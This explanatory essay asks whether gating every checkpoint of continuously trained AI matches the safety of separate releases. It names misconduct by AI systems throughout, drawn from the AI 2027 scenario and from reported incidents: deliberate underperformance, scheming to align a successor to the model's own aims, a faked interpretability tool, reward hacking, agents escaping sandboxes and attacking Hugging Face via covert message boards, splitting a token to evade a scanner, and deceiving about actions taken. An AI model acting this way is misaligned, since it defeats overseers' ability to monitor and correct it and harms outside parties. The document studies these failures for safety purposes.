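# Can testing every checkpoint make continuously trained AI as safe as separately released models?

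## How gradual drift leads to takeover in the scenarios, and where a check could stop it

Companies that build large AI models have mostly trained a model, tested it, released it and left it unchanged until its replacement was ready. Some forecasters expect training to continue after release, with the developer swapping in a new version every week or every day. Continuous training plays a large part in one detailed scenario of humans losing control of AI. The model's aims shift a little with each update, and by the time the company notices, the model is already building its own successor. The company could test every version before using it, but how much that would help depends on where in this sequence the tests come and what they can detect.

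A model of this kind is an artificial neural network, and its weights are the many numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. Training adjusts these weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of them that a developer can test, deploy or return to later. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its weights at one moment, and explains that teaching the model something new tends to overwrite what was there before. The same weights also hold the model's habits, such as admitting when it has failed a task, so new training could also overwrite those. This is one ordinary reason to expect value drift, a gradual change over many updates in what a model tends to pursue, away from what its developer intended.

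Much of the training at issue is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights towards whatever behaviour scored well. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a model can score well by doing something else. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a small real case at Cursor, which makes software for programmers. Cursor's coding model, Composer, has to issue commands to open files or run programs. It learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it lost nothing for code it did not write. The engineers saw through monitoring that the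 rate of edits was falling, and they changed the scoring.

Composer is also a working example of continuous training, since its weights keep changing while versions of the model are in use. A new checkpoint can go out as often as every five hours, according to an account by Cursor that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. The largest developers still release models weeks apart. In *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an article on the pace of AI releases, Sullivan (2026) counted a new flagship every 26 days from Anthropic and every 51 days from OpenAI from July to late September 2026. For general-purpose agents, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes weights that change every night as a future development, and today's learning on the job as text files fed back into the model's input.

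Release dates don't cover internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not it is ever released. Most of the scenario takes place during internal deployment.

### From daily updates to a successor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to automate AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a best guess, after about 25 tabletop exercises. At that time, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were later. They warn that the scenario is much less grounded after 2026.

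OpenBrain makes new versions of its first research model, Agent-1, so often that "finishes training" is already a loose term. With Agent-2, in January 2027, the company no longer plans to finish training. It trains the model almost continuously, using RL on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks, and every day it replaces the weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated. Each version can therefore pass its tendencies on to the next. By March, three data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public and uses it for AI research, where it triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms.

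That research leads to Agent-3. Earlier models wrote out their reasoning in English, but Agent-3 reasons in vectors, long strings of numbers that humans cannot read. OpenBrain also trains it in a new way, called iterated distillation and amplification. The company lets a model, M0, think for longer, runs many copies in parallel, and keeps only the best answers. The resulting system, Amp(M0), is slow and needs far more computation than usual, so the company trains a new model, M1, to reach the same answers quickly, then repeats the process with M1. The method works most easily in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, models have become good enough at judging quality to extend it to work that has no answer key. OpenBrain gives thousands of copies some computing power and a research challenge, and tells them that more impressive progress earns a higher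 score.

How this leads to bad aims is the most speculative part, and Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a guess. Early training gives Agent-3 the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but training for results then erodes that character. The meaning of "honest" loosens until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Subgoals also become detached from their original purpose. A model may at first gather information and resources to help its users, but tracing each step back to that reason takes computation, so training gradually removes the tracing and leaves the gathering. In their scenario, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, meaning that it pursues roughly what its developer intended. Agent-3 is misaligned but does not work against the company, whereas Agent-4 does.

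Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. In June, OpenBrain chooses near-continuous RL over new giant training runs, partly because it is short of computing power. Copies of Agent-3 and of Agent-4 itself grade Agent-4's work and conduct, and the grades feed back into its training, so it learns to satisfy its graders. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Their work includes designing Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to align with its own aims rather than the company's written specification.

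A takeover chain is a series of steps that leads from ordinary training to systems that humans no longer control. Stopping a step that the later ones depend on prevents takeover by that route, though not necessarily by others.

### What OpenBrain's tests find

In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team tests Agent-3 with many of the methods that researchers discuss today. It stages temptations, for instance by telling the model that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. It gives the model the same problem twice under different framings and wipes its memory in between. It trains probes to detect activity inside the network associated with bad behaviour. Weaker models, including Agent-2, read the output because humans need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one.

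Researchers catch Agent-3 fabricating data less often as training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning problems, where researchers can tell a true answer from a false one, but on vaguer questions it still tells people what they want to hear. OpenBrain had planned to align Agent-3, verify the result, and then use the model to align the next generation, but it starts the last stage before it has verified that Agent-3 is aligned.

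The tests of Agent-4 uncover more. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment research, which is odd unless the unaltered copies were deliberately doing it badly. Probes also flag activity related to deception and takeover during unrelated work. The probes are prone to false alarms, and no single finding is conclusive, but the safety team sends the leadership a memo asking them to shelve Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they think such scheming could very plausibly go undetected, so the scenario, if anything, overstates the testers' chances of catching it.

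A whistleblower leaks the memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In a later variation, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are one month behind. The scenario then splits into two branches, depending on how the committee votes.

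In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends the specification and retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. After some debate, OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work internally, and from then on the committee's evidence comes from the system it is meant to judge. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading a model's internals, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. In 2030, a successor that inherited these aims kills almost everyone.

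In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate frozen checkpoints of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The answers contradict one another, which lets the team work out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it meant to use on its successor. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and restarts Agent-3, an earlier version. The company loses its lead because of this rollback. Safer-1, the more transparent model that follows, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

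So *AI 2027* does not assume that nobody checks. Saved checkpoints are even decisive in the better ending, but nobody retrieves them until six of ten people have voted to distrust the model.

### Where a gate could act

OpenBrain has no checkpoint gate, a rule that no checkpoint may be used for a given purpose until the developer has tested and approved it for that purpose. The prevailing attitude in the company is that its methods seem to work and that doubters must prove otherwise, so it lets Agent-3 through when a test is inconclusive. A gate would require the company to hold the model back after the same result. Researchers have proposed a similar rule outside fiction. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that they had a model edit its own weights, with modest gains on mathematics problems, and that they ask for a person to approve every version a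 model makes of itself.

The earliest place for a check is inside the daily loop, before a new version of Agent-2 starts generating training data for the next one. OpenBrain filters that data for quality, but nobody in the story approves each day's weights. A check here could catch value drift after a single update, but it would have to finish within a day or slow the loop down.

A second gate could come before internal deployment. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 all work on OpenBrain's research without any public release, and this work lets a misaligned model help design the next one. When the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself onto outside servers and survive there, the company withholds it from the public but keeps using it internally. To stop this sequence, the gate would have to keep Agent-4 from working on the research or, failing that, keep Agent-5 out of the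 company's systems in November 2027.

OpenBrain already has checks before public release. Outside evaluators receive Agent-3-mini, a cheaper relative of Agent-3, a week before the public does, and find it alarmingly useful for designing biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as external only. In May 2027 the institute still hasn't been told about Agent-3, which is already at work inside the company. The White House doesn't give Britain and other close allies access until August, and then only limited access to some copies. In the race ending, Agent-5 reaches the public in 2028 with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case correctly argues that Agent-5 will refuse malicious requests. By then this makes little difference,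 because Kokotajlo and colleagues put humans' last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027.

### The objection and its two claims

The objection to this chain is that a developer can update a model every day without using each new version. OpenBrain could freeze the weights on any evening, test that checkpoint as it would test a new product, compare it with the last approved version, and keep using the approved one until the new one passes. The weights would change many times between approvals, but they also change many times in the long training run behind any separate release, before anyone relies on the result. On this view, continuous training only produces candidates, and the danger depends on which ones the developer accepts. If the developer required approval at the right points, continuous training would carry no more risk than a series of separate releases.

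That conclusion compares the two approaches and doesn't show that either is safe. If a company's tests missed a seriously misaligned model nine times in ten under both approaches (an invented figure), continuous training would be no riskier than separate releases, but both would be unsafe. Alternatively, daily updates might double a risk that was negligible to begin with. Evidence that tests fail counts against the safety of both approaches. It affects the comparison only if tests fail more often, or matter less, for a model that keeps changing.

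*AI 2027* gives less support than one might expect to the idea that continuous training is the deciding factor in takeover. The tests of Agent-3 are inconclusive because an honest model and a skilled liar would score alike, and the same would be true if Agent-3 had been frozen in April and sold as a finished product. Its unreadable reasoning makes it even harder to assess. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if models still reasoned in mostly faithful English, a condition that doesn't depend on how often the weights change. Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 also arrive as distinct new systems, the last with a substantially different architecture, so part of the change in aims comes in jumps, at points where even a traditional developer would expect to test. Ajeya Cotra's argument in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures,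 the easiest path to transformative AI* gives the idea similarly limited support. She holds that takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions, and the one called "racing forward" concerns how aggressively companies try to train powerful models.

The pace of updating does matter when tests are slow. OpenBrain's tests of Agent-3 take months, and by June the company has settled on near-continuous further training, so the results could easily describe weights that are no longer in use. A developer that keeps a released model fixed avoids this problem. Under continuous training, a check before deployment avoids it only if the approved version stays in use until its replacement has been tested, and a company two months ahead of its rival may not want to wait.

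## The case that testing every checkpoint makes continuous training no riskier than separate releases

In continuous training, some machines keep training the model while others answer requests with a saved copy, whose weights stay fixed until the developer loads a newer one. Users therefore get a series of frozen models, just as they would if the developer released a new model once a year. The only difference is that the gaps are shorter, so the tests that make a yearly release acceptable should also make a weekly one acceptable.

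This argument is pieced together from developers' descriptions of their own checks and critics' replies to them, and no one quoted below makes all of it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues set out one part in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). They define scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of aims that a developer did not intend, and treat the risk from it as the product of three probabilities: that a model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that the result is unacceptable if it does. A developer could argue that the second probability is low because tests would catch a scheming model before it schemed in use. Balesni and colleagues accept this only as support for other arguments, because they think the science of showing that a model is aligned is too immature for it to be the main one.

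*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes two OpenAI employees who defend another part of the case. One, who posts as roon, took it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken a popular internal model offline for more testing, even though this somewhat hindered its own research. The other, Dean Ball, called for careful measurement and monitoring rather than alarm or complacency. Both were defending the handling of a single model, not making a general claim about how often a developer can safely update.

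### Why smaller steps might be safer

Frequent updates could even make a developer's job easier. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised an early version of OpenAI's safety policy. The policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective training compute" doubled, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised the short interval, noting that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous capability might therefore appear over a threefold increase or less, and a developer who tested less often could miss it until much later. The same reasoning applies equally to what models tend to do. Testing unfinished models is also not new. *Common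 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that developers' policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

A problem is also easier to trace to its cause when each step is small. If a model starts to overstate its results between Monday and Tuesday, engineers only have to check one day's tasks, grades and settings. They can also search saved checkpoints for the update that caused a change. If the first of 64 checkpoints is honest and the last is dishonest, testing one near the middle shows which half contains the change, and six rounds of halving are enough to find the update responsible. This works when a tendency appears at one point and persists, but not when it grows a little with every update, because then no single update is responsible.

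Undoing a small step should also sacrifice less progress. A company that restores last week's model gives up a week of improvement, whereas a company that withdraws its annual release may have nothing recent to fall back on. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses a lot of progress when it retreats because it has to go back a whole generation, from Agent-4 to Agent-3. If going back meant losing only a little progress, managers would have less reason to decide against it.

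Weekly approval gives a developer 52 chances a year to make a mistake instead of one. Supporters can reply that each approval covers far less change and so carries far less risk, though this depends on whether tests can detect changes that small.

### One checkpoint's passage through the gate

Suppose a company trains its coding agent every night and wants to deploy Tuesday's version. Engineers first freeze that version by saving its weights and recording everything else that will affect its behaviour, such as its standing instructions, the tools it can call and any stored notes it can read. Training continues on another copy.

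Testers then measure what the frozen version can do, such as whether it could break into a protected network. They also run an alignment assessment, which measures whether it tends to deceive people, exceed its permissions or resist oversight. They compare the results with those of the version now in use and those of an old frozen checkpoint, which serves as a fixed reference for every later one. Whoever has authority to approve the version then accepts it, rejects it or asks for more evidence, and the current version stays in use meanwhile. If this takes two weeks, the company can skip the checkpoints it produced during that time.

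Approval at first allows only limited use, because real work differs from any test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a stage, in which the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods. When the model did things that earlier tests had not captured, OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access.

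If a version does well with a few users, the company gives it more users and wider permissions. The company keeps the old version ready in case it needs to roll back.

### Five conditions for equal risk

Two developers who deploy the same weights with the same inputs, tools and permissions face the same risk, even if only one of them trained continuously. How the weights were trained matters only if it affects something the testing gate doesn't control. This could happen in five ways, and the developer must rule out all of them for continuous training to be no riskier than separate releases.

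The gate has to cover every version that acts, whether or not the public can use it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skill and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. A gate before release could not have prevented this, because the break-in happened during a test. Versions that have not yet passed the gate therefore need confinement. So do the constantly changing weights inside any long RL run, including one that ends in a conventional release, so up to this point the risk is the same for both approaches.

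Continuous training and separate releases differ if a developer's rules cover mainly the models it releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. (*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment more broadly, to include applying a system to certain real-world tasks.) A company that updated its internal model daily and its public model monthly would use about thirty versions internally for each one it released.

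The second condition is that the developer compares each new version with a fixed reference, because comparing it only with the previous version can miss a gradual change. If a rule rejects a new version only when its rate of deceptive answers is more than half a percentage point above its predecessor's, a model could go from 2% to 22% in forty updates without failing. If the developer kept the 2% version as the reference and allowed a total rise of three points, the same model would fail at the seventh update.

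Test results show how much the choice of reference can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI models through simulated hacking exercises with the company's standard safeguards switched off. It counted how often each model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets a system through software it relies on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.5 never did so, in a smaller set of tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. A successor that scored 29% would look no worse than Astra but much worse than GPT-5.5. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation might have affected some of the behaviour. Even a fixed reference shows only how far a model has moved, so a model that stays close to a misaligned reference could still be dangerous.

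The tests must also measure the tendencies that matter. During the internal use that OpenAI described, a scanner blocked the company's long-running model after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. A test that checked each action separately could have passed every step. Even a well-chosen test could miss a tendency if the model recognizes that it may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness.

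An unsafe model released separately could pass the same tests. Continuous training adds risk if the developer keeps training against one set of tests, since the model may learn to pass those in particular. But OpenAI reports that when its models improved on tests derived from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in actual use. thezvi replies that trying a model out and learning from its failures can work if it leads the company to the underlying problem, but he thinks patching one marginal fault after another only postpones a worse failure.

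Fourth, the developer has to stop using any version that fails a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in August 2026 the company called in its safety, security and research teams for its most serious alerts. If the teams could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were "expected to pause the activity". Such a rule fails if nobody responds, or if the people who respond would rather carry on. Continuous training adds another weakness because it keeps producing new versions to test. If Tuesday's version fails, the company can submit Wednesday's, and with noisy tests one will eventually pass. The developer therefore has to find out why a version failed before it submits the next one.

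The last condition is that drift can't bypass the tests through anything outside the weights. Today's agents can save notes that later sessions read. If a version that failed its tests had left a note on how to get round a permission check, the approved version could read and follow it, even though its own weights had passed every test. Balesni and colleagues think the most worrying schemers would keep the same goals across sessions, probably because the weights encode those goals, which is a reason to concentrate on testing weights. But their definition of scheming also includes behaviour that a model picks up from its inputs while in use.

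Training data can also pass on drift. A rejected version may already have written training examples for its successor or graded the successor's work. If the developer restores the earlier weights but keeps training on those examples or grades, the tendency it just removed could return. A company that makes separate releases may reuse data too, but it usually has more time to find a fault before the next model depends on that data.

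### OpenAI's rules for training and deployment

OpenAI has published procedures that come close to a checkpoint gate, first in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier RL run. This goes further than a rule about how models are used, because it can stop the training itself. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

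Under these guidelines, several senior people review the safety case, and each can veto the run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the run should pause automatically, which would close part of the gap in the August rule. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to identify every use they have made of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, and undo its effects, which directly addresses the problem of contaminated training data.

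The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which a run cannot continue. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. Developers should use checkpoints from current training runs to attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models work, and keep unalterable records of what agents did. The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment.

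thezvi thinks that a company which carried out the whole list would be far ahead of present practice, though still without an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like developers to count an attempted breach as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard stops it. For a checkpoint gate this would be a real improvement, since a blocked attempt is as good a sign of what a model tends to do as a successful one.

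OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the checks to deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. In the research stage OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and now trains frontier models without live internet access, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Once a model reaches internal deployment, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. It has also built a central control that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

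These reviews suit a model that moves from researchers to staff to the public and then stays the same. To screen every checkpoint of a continuously trained model, each new set of weights would have to start again at the research stage, however well the previous set had done. If an earlier version's approval carried over to its updates, most of the versions put into use would never have passed a review of their own.

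A developer could instead require a new review whenever a model had changed by a certain amount. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, describes a similar proposal, in which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive capability threshold, judged partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A month of nightly updates and a single monthly release would trigger the same review if they reached the same score. But a model's values could change substantially without changing its score, and this rule would not trigger a review in that case.

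### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that comparison can stop a model's release. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the release, The Business Times reported in *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

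According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by thezvi, the new model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month. The new model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that it remains difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles and still keeps within its limits. Measuring only how much work the model finished would have shown an improvement, but OpenAI also measured its conduct, found a regression, and gave up a planned launch as a result. Altman described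 the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, which is how someone who trusts checkpoint testing would want a company to treat it.

OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, the network from which further RL produces a finished version, and plans to build later members of the GPT-6 family on it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will look for the root cause and use RL to reward the correct behaviour. If the faults came from the last round of RL, going back to the base model resembles a rollback and may well remove them. But if they came from something the next run will share, they could return, perhaps in a form the same tests do not detect.

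The decision also concerned release to users. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well, but she described "an extremely high bar" for shipping to users, so the same test results might not have ended internal use. GPT-6 Astra, the model that compared favourably, carried out simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the UK institute's runs. Rejecting its successor kept the public from getting something worse, and a comparison can't guarantee more than that. The two models were also separate releases about a month apart, and the difference between them was clear enough to act on, whereas a nightly update might change a model much less.

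### Precedents in other industries

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI researchers for treating a safety case as a justification written once a system is ready to deploy. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. Their criticism applies equally to annual and nightly releases. A company that recorded and tested its checkpoints throughout training might even come closer to what they want, if it used the results to change how it trained. But they also object to dividing a safety case into separate parts for separate phases, and the same objection would apply to hundreds of small approvals with no overall argument.

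The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for software that changes after approval. The maker of a program that screens eye photographs for disease would ordinarily need a new FDA review before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the program. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new review for each one.

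Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, such a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the program on images from a new type of camera. It should set out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the program, and test and introduce each new version, and what results each version must achieve. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and in combination. When the FDA decides whether a later device is substantially equivalent to one with such a plan, it compares the later device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which serves as a form of fixed reference.

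In effect, the FDA approves the test that updates must pass, and the manufacturer applies it to each one. This shows that a regulator can accept frequent changes without examining every version itself, which gives the objection some support. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, within the device's intended use. Value drift is unplanned, and it would occur in a model whose uses may include almost any work a person can do at a computer. An eye-scanning program also has a narrow task and can be tested on images that specialists have already diagnosed. It cannot recognise a test and behave better during it, and it is not used on patients while the FDA is deciding, whereas a general-purpose model may already be writing its developer's code at that stage.

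## The case that approval before release comes too late

Some researchers think that approval before release comes too late, because a powerful AI model can do harm while its developer is still deciding whether to release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a company can endanger the public simply by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. It likens tests before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, but those tests come before sale because the buyer faces most of the risk.

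Someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, which tests before release do little to prevent. Employees could misuse the model in secret. The model could pursue aims that nobody gave it by sabotaging further research, copying its weights to outside computers or persuading people to help it. METR notes that this could happen even during training. A company can end the danger from misuse or misbehaviour by switching the model off, but the weights are still worth stealing, even if the model has failed every test. A company that saves old checkpoints for comparison and rollback has to guard those as well.

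METR thinks testing before release is probably necessary but not enough. It wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what a model will be able to do so that they don't train one they can't handle. It also asks for stronger internal security and monitoring. The argument applies just as well to a company that releases one model a year, because it doesn't depend on how often the weights change.

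### From internal use to loss of control

Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explained in *AI Behind Closed Doors* why a company's most powerful systems might never come up for approval before release. They wrote for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. An AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers are its researchers, so it has a strong reason to use its best model to do their work. Faster research widens its lead over rivals, and the company may then decide it gains more by keeping the model to itself than by selling it. Stix and colleagues think some systems may only ever be used inside the company that built them.

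Their path to loss of control begins when a company unknowingly uses a scheming model for AI research. The work gives the model access to resources inside the company, perhaps with fewer safeguards than a customer's version would have. The model secretly uses its position to gain more access and resources. If the company has also replaced some of its safety researchers with the model, the model may be running the checks that should expose it. Eventually the company loses control of it. Agent-4 follows much the same path in *AI 2027*.

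Requiring models to pass tests before internal deployment could break this chain at its first step, provided the tests can detect scheming, and Stix and colleagues recommend such tests. They are arguing for earlier approval, and a developer who screens every checkpoint before staff can use it has already largely accepted that argument.

### Why a model acts before anyone can approve it

METR's remark about training is harder to answer, because reinforcement learning changes the model after each batch of tasks. Suppose a company approves a checkpoint and resumes training from it. The approved weights attempt one batch, then the developer adjusts them, and a slightly different model that nobody has tested attempts the next. This repeats until the run ends, so almost every attempt after the first batch comes from weights that nobody has approved.

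This matters because a model learning to do office work or write software, unlike one learning only to do sums, has to open files, run programs and install packages on real computers. The company can't avoid the problem by testing each version before it attempts any tasks, because a behavioral test also lets the model act. Safety before approval therefore depends on what the model can access and whether someone is monitoring it.

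### The July 2026 incident

Models can cause harm before they are released. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. OpenAI never intended to release it, so a requirement for approval before release would never have applied to it.

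The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run tried to get out to the internet on 8 May, after receiving a task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also begun to leave one another notes on a shared server for software packages, which gradually became a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security alarms in July still didn't know about the board.

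OpenAI had several chances to stop the test. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to halt it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server out of service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

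Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents were looking mainly for details of how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

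The incident shows that a model can harm an outside company without any long-term plan, and before anyone has considered approving it for use. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than plotting to take over, and OpenAI found some that refused to join because they judged the attack unethical.

Training also rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings beyond what the task allowed increasingly often during the run. Some earned high scores by doing so, which reinforced the habit. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. Untested actions during training can therefore cause immediate damage and also shape the version later submitted for approval.

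Testing the finished product might not have revealed the problem. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside the limits of its task during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A product can therefore pass a test while the same weights remain dangerous in a research environment.

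### Escapes during training

In September, a model reached the live internet during a training run that should have been isolated from it. IT之家 dates this to 20 September and describes the access as limited. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models afterwards. Because the model was still in training, even requiring approval before internal deployment would have come too late to prevent this access.

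Such events can be rare and still happen many times during training. Attempts to get round network restrictions reportedly occurred in about 0.05% of the training episodes (single tries at a task) of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and succeeded in about 0.01%. At those rates, a hypothetical run of a million episodes would include about 500 with an attempt and 100 with a success. The rates don't measure how serious each case was, and a model that fetches a missing file does far less harm than one that attacks another company.

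Mythos Preview also shows how little a release decision may cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from general release, largely because of its skill at hacking, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. When Anthropic published the card on 7 April, an early version had already been in internal use for six weeks, after a short separate review, and the training episodes had happened before that use began.

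### Monitoring during training

If a model acts before anyone can approve it, one remedy is to monitor it while it acts. OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs before July, but it did not run its monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. In August it began requiring monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

The monitoring works in stages, with the more intensive checks reserved for the most suspicious cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as of late October. During a frontier RL run, a second model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent can read the available transcripts, reconstruct what happened and run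 code in isolation to examine the evidence. Some cases then go to a human. For other kinds of work, a less intensive first stage looks for warning patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5% of what that stage clears to the next one, in case it missed something.

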